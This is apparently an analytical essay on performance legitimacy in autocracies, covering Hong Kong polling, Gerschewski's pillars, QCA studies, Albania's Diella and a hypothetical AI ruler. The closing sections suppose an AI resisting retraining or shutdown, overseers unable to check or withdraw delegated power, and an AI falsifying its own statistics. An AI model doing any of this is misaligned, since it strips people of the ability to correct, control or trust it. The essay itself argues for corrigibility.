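| February 2019 | 27.6% | 2.8% (2018) |
| Early 2025 | 13.5% | 2.5% (2024) |

The first two rows favour the view that people judge a government by its results. Satisfaction fell by 39 points in ten months as the Asian financial crisis arrived. People lost no say over the government in that time, and they regained some in May 1998, when they elected a legislature to replace the one Beijing had arranged for the handover.

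In November 2013 the economy was growing and unemployment was little more than 3 per cent, yet fewer people were satisfied than in the depths of the crisis. Some results were bad despite the growth. House prices had roughly doubled in five years, which could leave a young couple worse off. But satisfaction also fell from 19.0 to 13.5 per cent between September and October that year, according to the Hong Kong Institute of Asia-Pacific Studies. That October the government refused a television licence to a popular newcomer without properly explaining why, and tens of thousands of people protested about how officials had made the decision.

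A strong economy and a popular government did not end the demand for universal suffrage in Hong Kong. In October 2005, with the economy growing by about 7 per cent, HKUPOP, a university polling group, found that 62 per cent of people trusted the government, the highest figure since the handover. Less than six weeks later, somewhere between 63,000 and 250,000 people marched for universal suffrage. The marchers may have come mainly from the other 38 per cent, so this does not show that the same people both trusted the government and wanted universal suffrage.

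In the two years before the 2019 protests, the Hong Kong Institute of Asia-Pacific Studies measured satisfaction at between about 27 and 36 per cent, and unemployment fell to its lowest level in two decades. More people were satisfied than in 1998, a much worse year that saw no comparable unrest. None of the protesters' five demands mentioned housing or incomes, although Chinese state media blamed the price of housing. Housing costs may have made young people readier to protest, since families were waiting more than five years for a public flat.

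Ratings of the government seem to have moved with the economy in 1998 and with several factors later. The biggest protests mostly followed decisions about laws, courts and elections. This makes sense if being satisfied with a government is different from accepting its right to rule, as in Weber's usage.

Hong Kong's history doesn't isolate the effect of having no vote, because other things also changed between the 1970s and the 2010s. Beijing replaced London as the ultimate ruler, the Basic Law promised universal suffrage, and a better-educated generation grew up that had never been refugees. Any of these changes could explain why people demanded a vote more strongly than their parents had. *Noises and Interruptions* (2023), a CUHK study, found that Hong Kong people were passionate about democracy but also worried that it might harm the economy and make government less efficient.

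### Patriots only

In November 2019, while the protests continued, Hong Kong held elections for its district councils, which advise on local matters. Turnout was a record 71 per cent, and the pro-democracy camp won about 57 per cent of the vote and control of 17 of the 18 councils.

Beijing responded by suppressing the opposition and reducing the public's vote. On 30 June 2020 it imposed a national security law, with penalties of up to life imprisonment for secession, subversion, terrorism and collusion with foreign forces. Courts later jailed 45 opposition figures for between four and ten years over an unofficial primary election. In March 2021 Beijing rewrote the election rules so that only people an official committee judged to be "patriots" could stand. Voters had directly elected half of a 70-member legislature, and they now elect 20 of 90 members. A largely pro-Beijing election committee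 picks 40, and industries and other groups pick the remaining 30 (The Independent, 2025). The vetting keeps the opposition off the ballot, which is a stricter control than Singapore's group constituencies, which make it harder for the opposition to win seats.

*Anti-ELAB Movement, National Security Law, and Heterogeneous Institutional Trust in Hong Kong* used the sudden arrival of the security law as a natural experiment. It found that the pro-establishment camp became more satisfied with the territory's institutions, while democrats lost a great deal of trust in them. People who had wanted the unrest to end counted repression among the government's results.

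Trust in the government remained low. In CUHK's *Survey findings on Hong Kong government's popularity in February 2025* (2025), 21.8 per cent of respondents trusted the government and 34.1 per cent distrusted it. By May, CUHK (2025) found that 26.7 per cent trusted it. These figures may be too high, because critics have reason to be careful with pollsters and more than 150,000 residents have moved to Britain under a visa scheme opened in 2021. But polls differ a good deal. In a survey by Path of Democracy, a Hong Kong think tank, 42.3 per cent were satisfied with the government and only 29.4 per cent with the legislature.

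Hong Kong held its second legislative election under the new rules on 7 December 2025. Turnout was 31.9 per cent, compared with 30.2 per cent in 2021 and 58 per cent in 2016, the last election under the old rules. SigmaLive's *Hong Kong election turnout slumps to near-record low* reports that the government tried to raise turnout with longer polling hours, reward cards and an official pop song, but that slightly fewer people voted than in 2021. The percentage rose only because the electoral roll had shrunk by nearly 8 per cent. In the election committee, whose members choose 40 legislators, 1,458 of 1,466 voted, according to the Hong Kong government's *Legislative Council General Election provisional voter turnout* (2025).

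Associated Press' *Hong Kong voter turnout rate edges up despite public anger over deadly fire* (2025) judged that the turnout spared the government embarrassment but was not a strong endorsement. People stay at home for many reasons, and urging others to boycott an election has been a crime since 2021, so nobody could openly organise a boycott. Still, earlier turnouts in Hong Kong help to interpret the figure. Sociologists concluded from the 27 per cent turnout for the Urban Council in 1971 that people did not care about politics. But 71 per cent of registered voters came out in 2019, when a vote could embarrass the government, and less than a third did in 2021, when it no longer could. This fits Mok's explanation that people ignored the Urban Council because voting for it changed so little.

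Eleven days before the 2025 vote, a fire swept through a housing estate in the Tai Po district and killed at least 159 people, according to DW (2025). Residents had complained about the safety of the renovation work there. A student circulated a petition for an independent inquiry, and the police arrested him on suspicion of sedition. A few days later, the Chief Executive announced an independent committee, led by a judge, to investigate the fire.

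## What comparisons across many regimes show

People in Hong Kong protested while their incomes were growing, and Indonesians rose up when theirs collapsed. A few cases cannot show which pattern is general, because any two differ in many ways. Political scientists have therefore compared dozens of autocracies.

Most such comparisons estimate the effect of one factor while holding the others constant. This suits Gerschewski's theory badly because he expects hard repression to help a government that rests on ideology and harm one that rests on results, so hard repression has no single effect to estimate. Replying to other researchers in *Die drei Säulen und das Überleben elektoraler Autokratien*, Gerschewski (2017) compares the supports to chemicals that react with each other and produce something new, a comparison he borrows from the philosopher John Stuart Mill.

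### How to look for combinations

Qualitative comparative analysis (QCA), which the American sociologist Charles Ragin developed in the 1980s, is a method for this kind of question. The researcher records which conditions each regime had and whether it lasted, groups regimes that had the same conditions, and looks for groups in which all or nearly all lasted.

| Group | Results | Ideology | Soft repression | Hard repression | Regimes | Lasted |
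|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes | no | 3 | 3 |
| B | yes | no | yes | no | 4 | 4 |
| C | no | yes | yes | yes | 3 | 3 |
| D | yes | no | yes | yes | 3 | 1 |
| E | yes | no | no | no | 2 | 0 |
| F | no | no | yes | no | 2 | 0 |

Every regime in groups A, B and C lasted. A and B differ only in ideology, so ideology made no difference there and the researcher can drop it. That leaves two recipes:

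*results + soft repression, without hard repression → lasts*

*ideology + soft repression + hard repression, without results → lasts*

Results alone were not enough in this example, since the regimes in group E delivered them and still fell. The recipe that includes results fails without them, as group F shows, but a regime can last without results by following the other recipe. The philosopher J.L. Mackie called such a condition an INUS condition, meaning an insufficient but necessary part of a combination that is unnecessary but sufficient. His example was a short circuit that burns down a house. The short circuit needs something flammable nearby to start the fire, and houses also burn down for other reasons.

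Researchers check the recipes by measuring consistency and coverage. Consistency is the share of regimes that lasted among those that followed a recipe, which is 100 per cent here. Coverage is the share of lasting regimes that followed a recipe. Ten of the eleven invented regimes that lasted did, so coverage is 91 per cent. The other survivor is in group D.

Real regimes rarely fit a plain yes or no, so Gerschewski uses a "fuzzy" version, which gives each regime a score between 0 and 1. Coverage then becomes

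*coverage = sum of the smaller of each regime's two scores (recipe and stability) ÷ sum of all stability scores*

A regime that scores 0.8 for stability and 0.6 for following the recipe adds 0.6 to the numerator and 0.8 to the denominator.

The method cannot show what happens under combinations of conditions that no regime has had. Four conditions make 16 possible combinations, and the invented regimes cover only six. Gerschewski distinguishes two forms each of legitimation, repression and co-optation, which makes six conditions and 64 combinations. With 45 regimes, at least 19 combinations have no example.

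### The combinations that lasted in East Asia

After writing a short history of each of the 45 autocratic regimes in East and Southeast Asia since 1945, Gerschewski (2023) applied the method to all of them in *A Systematic Test*. The regimes range from Pol Pot's Cambodia to modern Singapore, and this variety makes the region a good place to look for patterns. However, a country can count more than once, and its successive regimes have a lot in common.

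Two main combinations were associated with stability, the same two that Gerschewski expected in 2013. One combines ideology with hard repression and a party that binds the elite, as in North Korea. The other combines claims to legitimacy from results with soft repression and informal favours, as in Singapore. Taiwan moved gradually from the first to the second.

Gerschewski argues that certain supports go together because they are complementary, a term he takes from the study of capitalist economies. One support may supply what another lacks, two may push in the same direction, or one may increase the demand for another, as cheaper printers do for ink. Results and soft repression seem to fit the first description best, since rising incomes satisfy most people and limits on organising restrain those who remain dissatisfied.

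Gerschewski calls soft repression the most important INUS condition and describes it as "polyvalent", meaning that it works in more than one combination. So in his main combinations, results never keep a regime stable alone. This is evidence that rulers need the other supports, but it is weaker than it seems, because a good deal of soft repression is part of the definition of autocracy. A ruler who allowed free speech, free assembly and free candidacy would hardly count as an autocrat. A comparison of autocracies will therefore contain few regimes, if any, that delivered results without soft repression, and it can't show what would happen to such a regime.

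The finding about hard repression is clearer, because autocracies vary much more in how violent they are. The regimes that lasted by relying on results did not use it. Gerschewski, in *When Hard Repression Backfires*, reached the same conclusion with a more conventional statistical analysis. He argues that widespread physical violence is incompatible with claiming legitimacy from results. But the two studies are not independent, because they cover the same region and history. Violence may also sometimes be a symptom of instability rather than its cause, since a government is more likely to shoot at crowds when it is already in trouble.

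### Weyland's objections

Kurt Weyland, a political scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, admired Gerschewski's book but thought its evidence messier than its theory. According to Weyland's 2024 review, the book's combinations of conditions account for only about 70 per cent of the stability in the 45 regimes, and that figure includes two combinations that each fit a single country. One of these is the "Singaporean way" of ruling by results, which Gerschewski needed to explain his model case, Singapore.

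China after Mao fits none of the paths. Weyland describes it as a unique, many-sided autocracy, and Gerschewski treats it as an anomaly. This is a serious gap for research on performance legitimacy, because China is the largest country whose rulers claim it.

The other additional path, which Gerschewski calls "repression-cum-co-optation", relies on force without legitimation. If a regime can last by frightening most people and paying off the rest, then not every autocrat needs public acceptance.

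Weyland suspects that the book overrates consent in general. It devotes 37 pages to legitimation and 16 to repression, and it often refers to an unspoken contract between rulers and ruled, though people under a dictatorship may have no choice. He asks whether a regime could survive with the firm support of its own staff, who would control everyone else by force. Elite splits and coups bring down far more autocracies than popular uprisings do. Gerschewski does not dispute this. *New thinking about how authoritarian rule works* (2023), a blog post on the book, quotes him as writing that coups remain the most common way for an autocracy to end.

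Gerschewski argued in 2017 that rulers also seek legitimacy to keep down the cost of repression and co-optation. A ruler whom most people accept needs fewer police and can keep his generals loyal for less money. Acceptance could therefore matter a good deal even where the immediate danger is a coup. The argument is reasonable, but a count of which regimes lasted cannot test it, because the count does not measure what rulers spent to survive.

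Weyland is also struck by how often autocracies fall, especially those that rule by results. He would rather start from the work of the political scientist Milan Svolik, who puts violence at the centre of dictatorship. He doubts that the two combinations would fit Africa, Latin America or the Middle East as well as they fit East Asia, because East Asia has had an unusual number of communist regimes. In 2017 Gerschewski himself wrote that nobody had yet tested the theory on all the world's autocracies.

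### Losing an election and losing power

In 2014, the political scientists Hans Lueders and Aurel Croissant tested the three pillars on a wider set of countries. They asked whether legitimation, repression and co-optation helped explain which autocratic governments lost elections held between 1990 and 2009. The pillars explained little where elections were competitive.

Steffen Kailitz and Dag Tanneberg objected that a ruler with strong pillars does not allow an election the government can lose. By the time such an election is held, the pillars have already weakened, and it is too late to look for their effect. Lueders and Croissant answered that they had only meant to study autocracies that hold elections. Gerschewski accepts that but agrees with the critics that a government can lose office while the regime survives. In Iran, the reformist Mohammad Khatami won the presidency in 1997 and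 his camp later lost control of parliament, but the country remained an autocracy throughout.

Gerschewski also disagreed with Lueders and Croissant about how to measure acceptance. Most of Lueders and Croissant's calculations used protest as a sign of weak legitimacy, although they knew the problems with this. Gerschewski replied that protest can occur only where repression leaves room for it, so it reflects both repression and legitimacy.

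Schneider and Maerz (2017), in *Legitimation, cooptation, and repression and the survival of electoral autocracies*, then ran a qualitative comparative analysis on the same data. They found that no pillar mattered on its own, but that two combinations, which they called "rigid" and "adaptive" authoritarianism, were associated with winning elections. The main difference between the two was how the government justified itself. Schneider and Maerz kept Lueders and Croissant's measures so that the results would be comparable, so their study shares the weaknesses of those measures.

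Their adaptive type resembles rule that relies on results and soft repression, but it also includes ideology and formal co-optation through bodies such as parties and parliaments. This led Gerschewski to ask whether autocracies that hold elections have to win people over with ideas as well as results. Singapore, with its Shared Values and doctrine of meritocracy, looks like an example.

Schneider and Maerz explained governments' election victories far better than their defeats. Part of the reason may be that the data contain 126 elections that governments did not lose and far fewer defeats. If governments won nine elections in ten, predicting victory every time would be right 90% of the time without explaining anything. Schneider and Maerz used checks designed to catch this problem. Still, the weaker explanation of defeats makes it hard to say which missing support brings a government down,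 and without knowing that, one cannot show that rulers need it.

Seraphine Maerz later applied the same method to 62 authoritarian regimes. She also found that several combinations were associated with regime survival, so Gerschewski's theory may include only two combinations partly because of the region he chose to study.

### What rulers claim for themselves

Recording how rulers justify themselves is much easier than finding out whether anyone believes them. V-Dem, a research institute in Sweden that rates political systems, has asked experts on each country to rate how far its government appeals to ideology, the leader's personal qualities, laws and procedures, and performance. El-Menshawy calls the data the first attempt to code different claims to legitimacy. The ratings cover 183 countries from 1900 to 2019, with an average of between five and six experts per country and year.

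Governments' claims to legitimacy average 2.15 for performance, 2.06 for laws and procedures, 2.03 for ideology and 2.00 for the leader, on a scale from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("almost exclusively"). The typical government makes all four claims in moderation, and few rely mainly on one.

Democracies stress procedures and performance, while autocracies rely more on ideology and the leader. Elected governments therefore boast about growth at least as much as autocracies do. Autocracies' appeals to ideology and the leader can grow when results get worse. In Russia, the emphasis on Vladimir Putin increased after he returned to the presidency in 2012, when the economic outlook had deteriorated. China's Communist Party has given more weight to security and national strength as growth has slowed.

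These figures support the modest point that rulers almost never justify themselves by results alone. They don't measure whether the claims persuade anyone, and an expert who already thinks of a country as a personal dictatorship may also rate its official speeches that way.

### Managing what people believe about results

Sergei Guriev, an economist, and Daniel Treisman, a political scientist, have a theory of why a ruler who talks about results would still need censorship. In their theory, citizens cannot directly observe how competent their ruler is. They see their own living standards and what the media report, while a small, informed elite knows more. The ruler can spend money on propaganda, on censoring the elite or buying its silence, or on police, but this leaves less for living standards.

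An invented example shows how silence can help him. Suppose people think at first that the ruler is as likely to be competent as not. They expect a free press to expose an incompetent ruler half the time and never to expose a competent one. No exposure appears. By the standard rule for updating a probability, the chance that he is competent is now

*(0.5 × 1) ÷ (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.67*

An incompetent ruler who secretly pays the newspapers to keep quiet gets the same benefit. Then comes a bad year, which happens to competent rulers one year in five and to incompetent ones three years in five. The chance falls to

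*(0.67 × 0.2) ÷ (0.67 × 0.2 + 0.33 × 0.6) = 0.40*

Without the newspapers' silence, the public's estimate of the chance that the ruler is competent would have started at 0.5 and fallen to 0.25. If people revolt once it drops below a third, the silence has kept him in power. Suppose a severe slump happens to competent rulers one year in twenty and to incompetent ones two years in five. Such a slump would lower the estimate from 0.67 to 0.20, and he would fall despite the silence.

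In Guriev and Treisman's full model, an incompetent dictator can survive, and even gain a reputation for competence, as long as economic shocks are not too large. Censoring the elite and buying it off are substitutes, and both work better alongside propaganda. The dictator uses violence against the public only when everything else has failed.

The method works only if people don't notice it. If everyone knows that the newspapers print no criticism, people learn nothing from its absence and the chance stays at one half. A ruler therefore has reason to control the press discreetly, as Singapore's government did through shareholders and management shares. Guriev and Treisman treat Lee Kuan Yew as a pioneer of this style of rule.

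They have also gathered evidence that it has spread. Recent dictators have tended to kill fewer opponents than earlier ones did, and to do more to hide their repression, imitate democracy and talk about performance. The public also tends to think better of these rulers than the informed elite does. These trends fit the theory, but they have other possible causes. For instance, political killing may have declined partly because the Cold War ended. Not every autocrat has changed, as the camps in Xinjiang show.

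In this theory, performance legitimacy depends on both results and control of information. The theory also implies that the better a ruler's real record is, the less he needs to hide. A competent ruler would gain from a free press, which would find nothing to expose, and would need censorship only as insurance against bad luck. So when a government delivers results and still censors, outsiders usually cannot tell whether it is insuring itself or knows something about its record that the public does not.

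### Seven governments side by side

The table compares seven governments by the supports they used and what became of them. The entries are rough judgements, and others might score some differently.

| Government | Results | Elections | Ideology | Co-optation | Repression | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore since 1965 | Strong | Managed | Moderate | Broad | Hard at first, then mostly soft | Same party in power |
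| China since 1989 | Strong, now slowing | No competitive national vote | Heavy | Broad | Soft and hard | Same party in power |
| Indonesia, 1968–98 | Strong, then a 13% slump | Tightly managed | Heavy | Narrow, tied to Suharto | Soft and hard | Ruler fell in the slump |
| Malaysia, 1969–2018 | Strong, with a slump of over 7% | Managed | Moderate | Broad, through a party | Mostly soft | Survived the slump, lost an election in 2018 |
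| South Korea, 1980–87 | Strong | No direct vote for president | Moderate, anti-communist | Mainly big business | Soft and hard | Conceded direct elections in a boom |
| Hong Kong under Britain, 1967–97 | Strong | Almost none until 1985 | Slight | Broad among the elite | Heavy in 1967, then mild | No mass revolt after 1967 |
| Hong Kong since 1997 | Mixed | Partly free until 2021 | Weak appeal | Mainly business | Mostly soft, hard from 2020 | Mass protests, then suppression |

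In these cases, slumps were dangerous for governments, but booms protected them much less than they would if survival depended mainly on results. Suharto fell during a slump, and satisfaction in Hong Kong dropped during one in 1998. But South Korea's military rulers gave way during a boom. Malaysia's governing coalition survived the slump of 1998 and then lost power in 2018, when the economy was growing by nearly 5 per cent, after a scandal over billions missing from a state investment fund.

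Guriev and Treisman's version better explains Indonesia, where the slump was too deep for any newspaper to hide. It explains South Korea and Hong Kong no better, because the largest protests there were about how the country chose its leaders, or about police violence and a law people feared, rather than the rulers' competence.

If governments instead survive mainly through force, they should last as long as they are able and willing to use it, whatever the economy does. South Korea fits this well, since Chun considered using the army and held back. So does China in November 2022, when police cleared the streets before the government dropped its Covid policy. Indonesia is less clear, because Suharto had a large and experienced army, but it was slow to respond to the riots. A defender of this view can always say that a fallen ruler used too little force, so no ruler's fall could count against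 it. Singapore is a better test, because its government came to rely much less on detention without trial and its hold on power did not weaken noticeably.

The third possibility is that only combinations of supports matter, so the same support can help one government and harm another. The best evidence for this view comes from hard repression, which has lasted for generations in North Korea. In South Korea, however, the death of a tortured student helped set off the protests that ended military rule. In Malaysia, the beating of Anwar Ibrahim turned many Malay voters against a government that had protected their incomes.

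Under Gerschewski's theory, results and hard repression also cannot last together, but China has combined them since 1989, and Suharto did so for three decades. Even if a strong ideology made the violence easier to justify in both regimes, they would then have mixed the theory's two combinations and still lasted a long time, which the theory predicts is unlikely. A weaker claim, that violence harms a government more when it has promised people comfort and order, fits all seven cases but is much harder to prove wrong.

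How a regime is organised seems to affect how long it lasts, which none of the three views directly predicts. Gerschewski cites work by Barbara Geddes and her colleagues showing that one-party regimes last longer than military regimes or those built around one person. In the table, the parties that governed China, Singapore and Malaysia all stayed in power through several changes of leader. Indonesia and South Korea had governing parties too, but generals had built their regimes, and both regimes ended around the time power was due to pass from one man to another. A party can offer ambitious people a career under the next leader, which neither a good growth rate nor a large police force can do. Seven famous cases cannot establish that organisation matters, but Geddes's comparison covers far more countries.

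## What an AI authority with only its results would lack

In all seven of those governments, the people in charge made speeches, handed out jobs and ordered arrests while claiming credit for growth. An AI authority might start with none of these tools. Whether it would have to rely on its results alone depends on where its powers came from.

An elected government could delegate decisions to an AI system, much as parliaments let central banks set interest rates. People who accept the government would then have a reason to accept the system's decisions, because the ministers they elected chose to use it and can stop. If an AI system governed with no elected government behind it, its record would be the only reason to obey it. Only this second kind of rule would test whether performance legitimacy is enough on its own, and no country has tried it.

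### Albania's AI minister

Albania has come closest to delegating authority to AI, at least in its announcements. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama, whose Socialist Party had won a parliamentary election that May, presented an AI-generated "minister" called Diella. According to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune (2025), Diella would manage and award every public tender in which the government hires private companies. Tenders have caused scandals in Albania for years, and Rama promised to make them "100% free of corruption". He was claiming legitimacy from results that Diella had not yet produced. A week later, the avatar's script for an address to parliament described its job more modestly, as helping people rather than replacing them (Fortune, 2025).

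Diella began as a chatbot on e-Albania, the state's online services portal. More than a year after the announcement, there is little sign that it awards contracts. An Albanian IT expert told DW there was no public evidence that it had become an autonomous decision-maker. Pérez reported in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (2026) that its role in tenders remained unclear and that the government said the project was still in development. Rama said at the Paris Peace Forum that he was working towards procurement run entirely by AI and very much hoped it would succeed, according to Java News' *Inteligjenca Artificiale do të jetë ndryshim loje*.

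Diella's clerical work is easier to document, though the figures come from the government's own video. According to 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*, it has handled more than three million exchanges with citizens since January 2025 and helped issue over 160,000 documents.

Prosecutors have been investigating the state agency that built Diella over suspected tender rigging. 24 Orë's *OCCRP* (2026) summarises a reporting network's investigation, which did not find Diella's development among the suspect tenders. Still, the public has to trust the agency before it can trust the software.

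On 8 October 2026 the Constitutional Court rejected a request by 39 opposition members of parliament to annul parts of the presidential decrees behind Diella. In reasons published a month later, it described Diella as a platform with no legal personality and no capacity to act independently, as Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) reports. The court held that using AI cannot create, transfer or replace public powers, and that the official who holds a power stays responsible for every action taken through the software.

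The judges did not decide whether a government may appoint an AI minister. 24 Orë's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja* (2026) explains that the majority thought the decrees only gave tasks to the prime minister and set no general rule the court could review. Two judges dissented, arguing that a minister has to be a natural person who bears political and legal responsibility, and that presenting Diella as a minister was more than a matter of image.

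So Diella has a minister's title but none of a minister's power. While students were demanding his resignation, Rama promised that AI would help detect problems in the civil service but would not decide whom to hire or dismiss, because responsibility for those decisions remains human and legal (Mesazhi's *Studentët i kërkojnë dorëheqjen, Rama premton hyrje me meritë në administratën publike*).

An AI authority can rely on an elected government's mandate only if someone is held accountable when things go wrong. In January 2021 the Dutch government resigned because its tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly by using a risk-scoring algorithm. Voters could judge the ministers at an election two months later, and they again made the prime minister's party the largest.

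A government can also delegate its powers and lose the ability to take them back. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, explains that parliaments can safely delegate to central banks and courts because they can monitor them, judge their performance and withdraw their powers. If an AI system understands its supervisors far better than they understand it, that relationship may reverse. Ministers would approve decisions they could not check, and every party might promise to keep the system because nobody else knew how to run the tax office. Elections would continue but decide little. Delegated rule could become rule justified by its record without anyone deciding that it should.

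### The three audiences

Suppose an AI system governed a country alone, with a good record on growth, order and public services. Gerschewski's three audiences (ordinary people, opponents and elites) would still matter.

Ordinary people would judge an AI authority much as they judge any government, by wages, rents and hospital queues. Its opponents would include the politicians it had displaced and people who object to being ruled by a machine. More growth would not remove that objection, just as growth did not satisfy the South Koreans who wanted to choose their president.

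The elite would be the greatest danger to an AI authority. A general needs loyal troops to remove a president, but a few engineers with access to the software, or whoever controls the power supply to the data centres, might be enough to remove an AI system. The owners of the company that built it, the officials who carry out its decisions and the police commanders would all have some power over it. They could also quietly retrain the system and leave it in place, and the public might not learn that its ruler had changed.

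An AI system could protect itself by resisting such interference, but this would make it far more dangerous to everyone else. Rost's conditions for an AI in government include corrigibility, meaning that the system accepts correction and shutdown, and Rost wants identifiable human institutions to have the authority to override it. Those institutions would need legitimacy of their own. If the public accepted them, the AI's legitimacy would come from them, as a delegated system's does. If a handful of engineers could override the AI instead, they would in practice be the government.

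### Whether it could acquire the other supports

The simplest substitute for an election is a vote of confirmation, in which people decide every few years whether to keep the system. A ruler can lose such a vote, as Chile shows. Augusto Pinochet, the general who had ruled since 1973, held one in October 1988 on whether he should stay for another eight years. He lost by 56 per cent to 44, although the economy grew by about 7 per cent that year. He left office because other commanders refused to ignore the result, and the air force chief conceded defeat publicly on the night of the vote. An AI authority would likewise need somebody able to make it stop if it lost.

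Chile also had experienced politicians ready to take over. After twenty years of AI rule, a country might have no one who had ever run a ministry, and many people would vote to keep the system because they feared what would follow. To make the vote meaningful, the country would have to keep training and paying human officials it did not otherwise need. That would be expensive and awkward to defend in a system that promised efficiency. If the AI authority held credible votes and won them, it would have a mandate and would no longer be ruling by results alone.

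It would also need such a procedure for succession. Developers replace AI systems far more often than parties replace leaders. Diella, for example, reached version 4.0 in less than two years. A new version may also behave differently from the one that produced the results. Lawrence Wong used an election to obtain a mandate distinct from his predecessors' achievements. Without a similar procedure, people could accept a new model only by trusting that it was enough like the old one.

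Ideology would be harder for an AI authority to use. The Chinese Communist Party says that it ended a century of national humiliation, and however historians judge that claim, Party members did fight in the wars. An AI system has no ancestors in the country and would not suffer with it in a defeat. Its designers can borrow national symbols, as the Albanian government did when it dressed its avatar in traditional costume, but a costume does not give people a reason to obey.

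The more natural ideology would be competence without self-interest, since a system has no relatives to enrich. This resembles Singapore's meritocracy, but a Singaporean parent can hope that a clever child will become a minister, whereas no child could grow up to take the AI's place. The doctrine also assumes that the ablest should rule, which the philosopher David Estlund calls the expert/boss fallacy. A doctor may know best what a patient should eat and still have no right to control the patient's diet. People sometimes accept such arguments from human rulers. But if the AI system wrote the school textbooks that taught the doctrine, pupils' agreement would be weaker evidence about its record, as the Chinese textbook study suggests.

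An AI authority could easily afford to co-opt possible rivals with contracts, seats on advisory committees and well-paid posts. But the most ambitious people want the top job, which would never fall vacant. And a system that claimed to be incorruptible would damage its own case by buying loyalty. Suharto had a similar problem when the monopolies that kept his allies loyal hindered economic recovery.

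Surveillance would be the easiest support for such an authority to add to its results, as "AI-tocracy" suggests with its evidence on facial recognition in China. The system would presumably already hold the tax, health and travel records it needs to run services, and could use them against critics with little more than a change of purpose. It might also avoid some of dictators' ignorance about public opinion by inferring from people's behaviour what they dared not say. But surveillance would make its record less convincing, because outsiders could not tell contentment from fear and could not easily check the system's own estimates.

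Governments today use force through police officers and soldiers, who can refuse. On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, in East Germany, and the security forces assembled there did not attack them. The Berlin Wall opened a month later. An AI authority that depended on human police would have to keep them loyal with pay or an ideology they believed. If it commanded armed robots instead, it could stay in power without anyone's acceptance.

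Consultation is the one area where an AI authority might do much better than any government so far. Two thirds of the Chinese counties in the experiment ignored a plain request for help, while a chatbot can answer everyone on the same day. Most of Diella's documented work is of this kind. But people in Shanghai also had hotlines during the 2022 lockdown, and the staff who answered had no power to reconsider it.

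### What people say they would accept

The best experiment on AI decisions in politics took place in April 2019, before today's chatbots. In *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making*, Starke and Lünich gave 572 people a short text about how the European Union divides its annual budget, with a pie chart of the result. Everyone saw the same chart and text except for the last paragraph, which the researchers varied at random. It said that EU politicians had made the decision, that an AI system had made it alone, or that the politicians had passed the AI's suggestions.

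Respondents then rated the process and the outcome on five-point scales. The table shows how much the ratings for the two AI versions differed from those for politicians alone.

| What people rated | AI alone | AI suggests, politicians decide |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens' say in the decision | −0.49 | −0.26 |
| Fairness of the process | −0.35 | no clear difference |
| Likelihood of reaching the EU's goals | −0.22 | no clear difference |
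| Acceptance of the decision | −0.35 | no clear difference |

Starke and Lünich had expected people to rate the AI above politicians on reaching goals, but people rated it lower, although the budget was identical. So people's view of the results depended partly on who had produced them, which is a bad sign for an authority that has only its results to justify it. Politicians also scored poorly on citizens' say in the decision, averaging only 1.9 out of 5.

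The differences are modest, though, and the respondents were volunteers from a German online panel who did not represent the population. They were also judging a plan, and none had seen an AI divide the budget well for ten years, which is how performance legitimacy is supposed to develop.

Public support for AI in government varies with the survey question. In a 2019 survey by the Center for the Governance of Change, a research centre at IE University in Spain, a quarter of Europeans were somewhat or totally in favour of letting an AI make important decisions about running their country. In its 2021 survey, 51 per cent supported cutting the number of members of parliament and giving those seats to an algorithm. Opinion may have shifted, but the later question also let people complain about politicians, and the algorithm would hold only a few seats alongside elected members. In the United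 States, the Pew Research Center reported in September 2025 that about seven in ten adults wanted AI to play at least some role in searching for financial crime, but far fewer wanted it to have a role in governing the country.

Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) asked people to bet on forecasts, for example of how well business students would do, made by either a statistical model or a human. People who had watched the model work were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the human, because they had also seen it make mistakes. They forgave the same mistakes more readily in people. In a later study, participants became much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts slightly. These experiments were not about politics and the stakes were a few dollars, so the findings transfer to government only loosely. Still, they suggest that people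 may give a machine less credit than a person for a good record, and that a little control over the machine can make them much more willing to accept it. Similarly, people in the European experiment rated the decision much the same once politicians made the final decision.

### Recognition and comprehension

The legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) that people want more than accurate decisions. They also want to know who wrote the rules, to hear reasons they can follow, and to be able to challenge mistakes. Good results therefore don't guarantee that people will accept an authority as legitimate, in Weber's sense of the word, and even a perfectly benevolent AI could face a crisis of legitimacy.

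His main evidence is social media. Platforms gave billions of people a cheap way to publish and organise, yet the public came to question why a few companies should decide what others may see. Meta, which owns Facebook, set up an Oversight Board that reviews its decisions like a court. In Abiri's view, such procedures can make people accept how a company moderates posts, but they cannot justify the company having that power at all.

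The precedent is weaker than he suggests. Most people kept using the platforms while complaining about them, which looks like toleration, and that may be all a government needs. The platforms' results were also in dispute, since critics blamed them for harming teenagers and spreading lies, so this was hardly a case of good performance going unrecognised. Users can also leave a website much more easily than citizens can leave a country.

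Abiri's remedies lead back to delegation. He wants institutions that people already treat as authoritative to set the rules for AI, officials to give reasons in familiar forms, and independent reviewers to hear challenges. A system that met these conditions would be backed by courts and legislatures, so any legitimacy it had would not come from its results alone.

Rost doubts that people could even judge the record of an AI whose abilities far exceeded their own. He starts from the philosopher Joseph Raz's view that an authority is legitimate if following its directives helps people do what they already have reason to do. This seems to favour a capable AI, because people need only check that following it has gone well, without understanding its reasoning. But Raz's test also requires that people be able to evaluate the authority independently.

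People living under an AI authority would know whether they had a job and whether the ambulance came. They would be much less able to see what risks the AI took to produce a good decade, or what it gave up. Comparing their country with its neighbours would not help if every neighbour had handed power to a similar system.

The greatest problem is that the ruler might keep the books. Suppose people think an AI authority is as likely to be good as bad, and that good systems have good years nine times in ten and bad ones three times in ten. After independent statisticians report a good year, the chance that the system is good is

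*(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75*

If the system compiles the statistics itself, and a bad one can invent good years as often as a good one has them, the calculation becomes

*(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.5*

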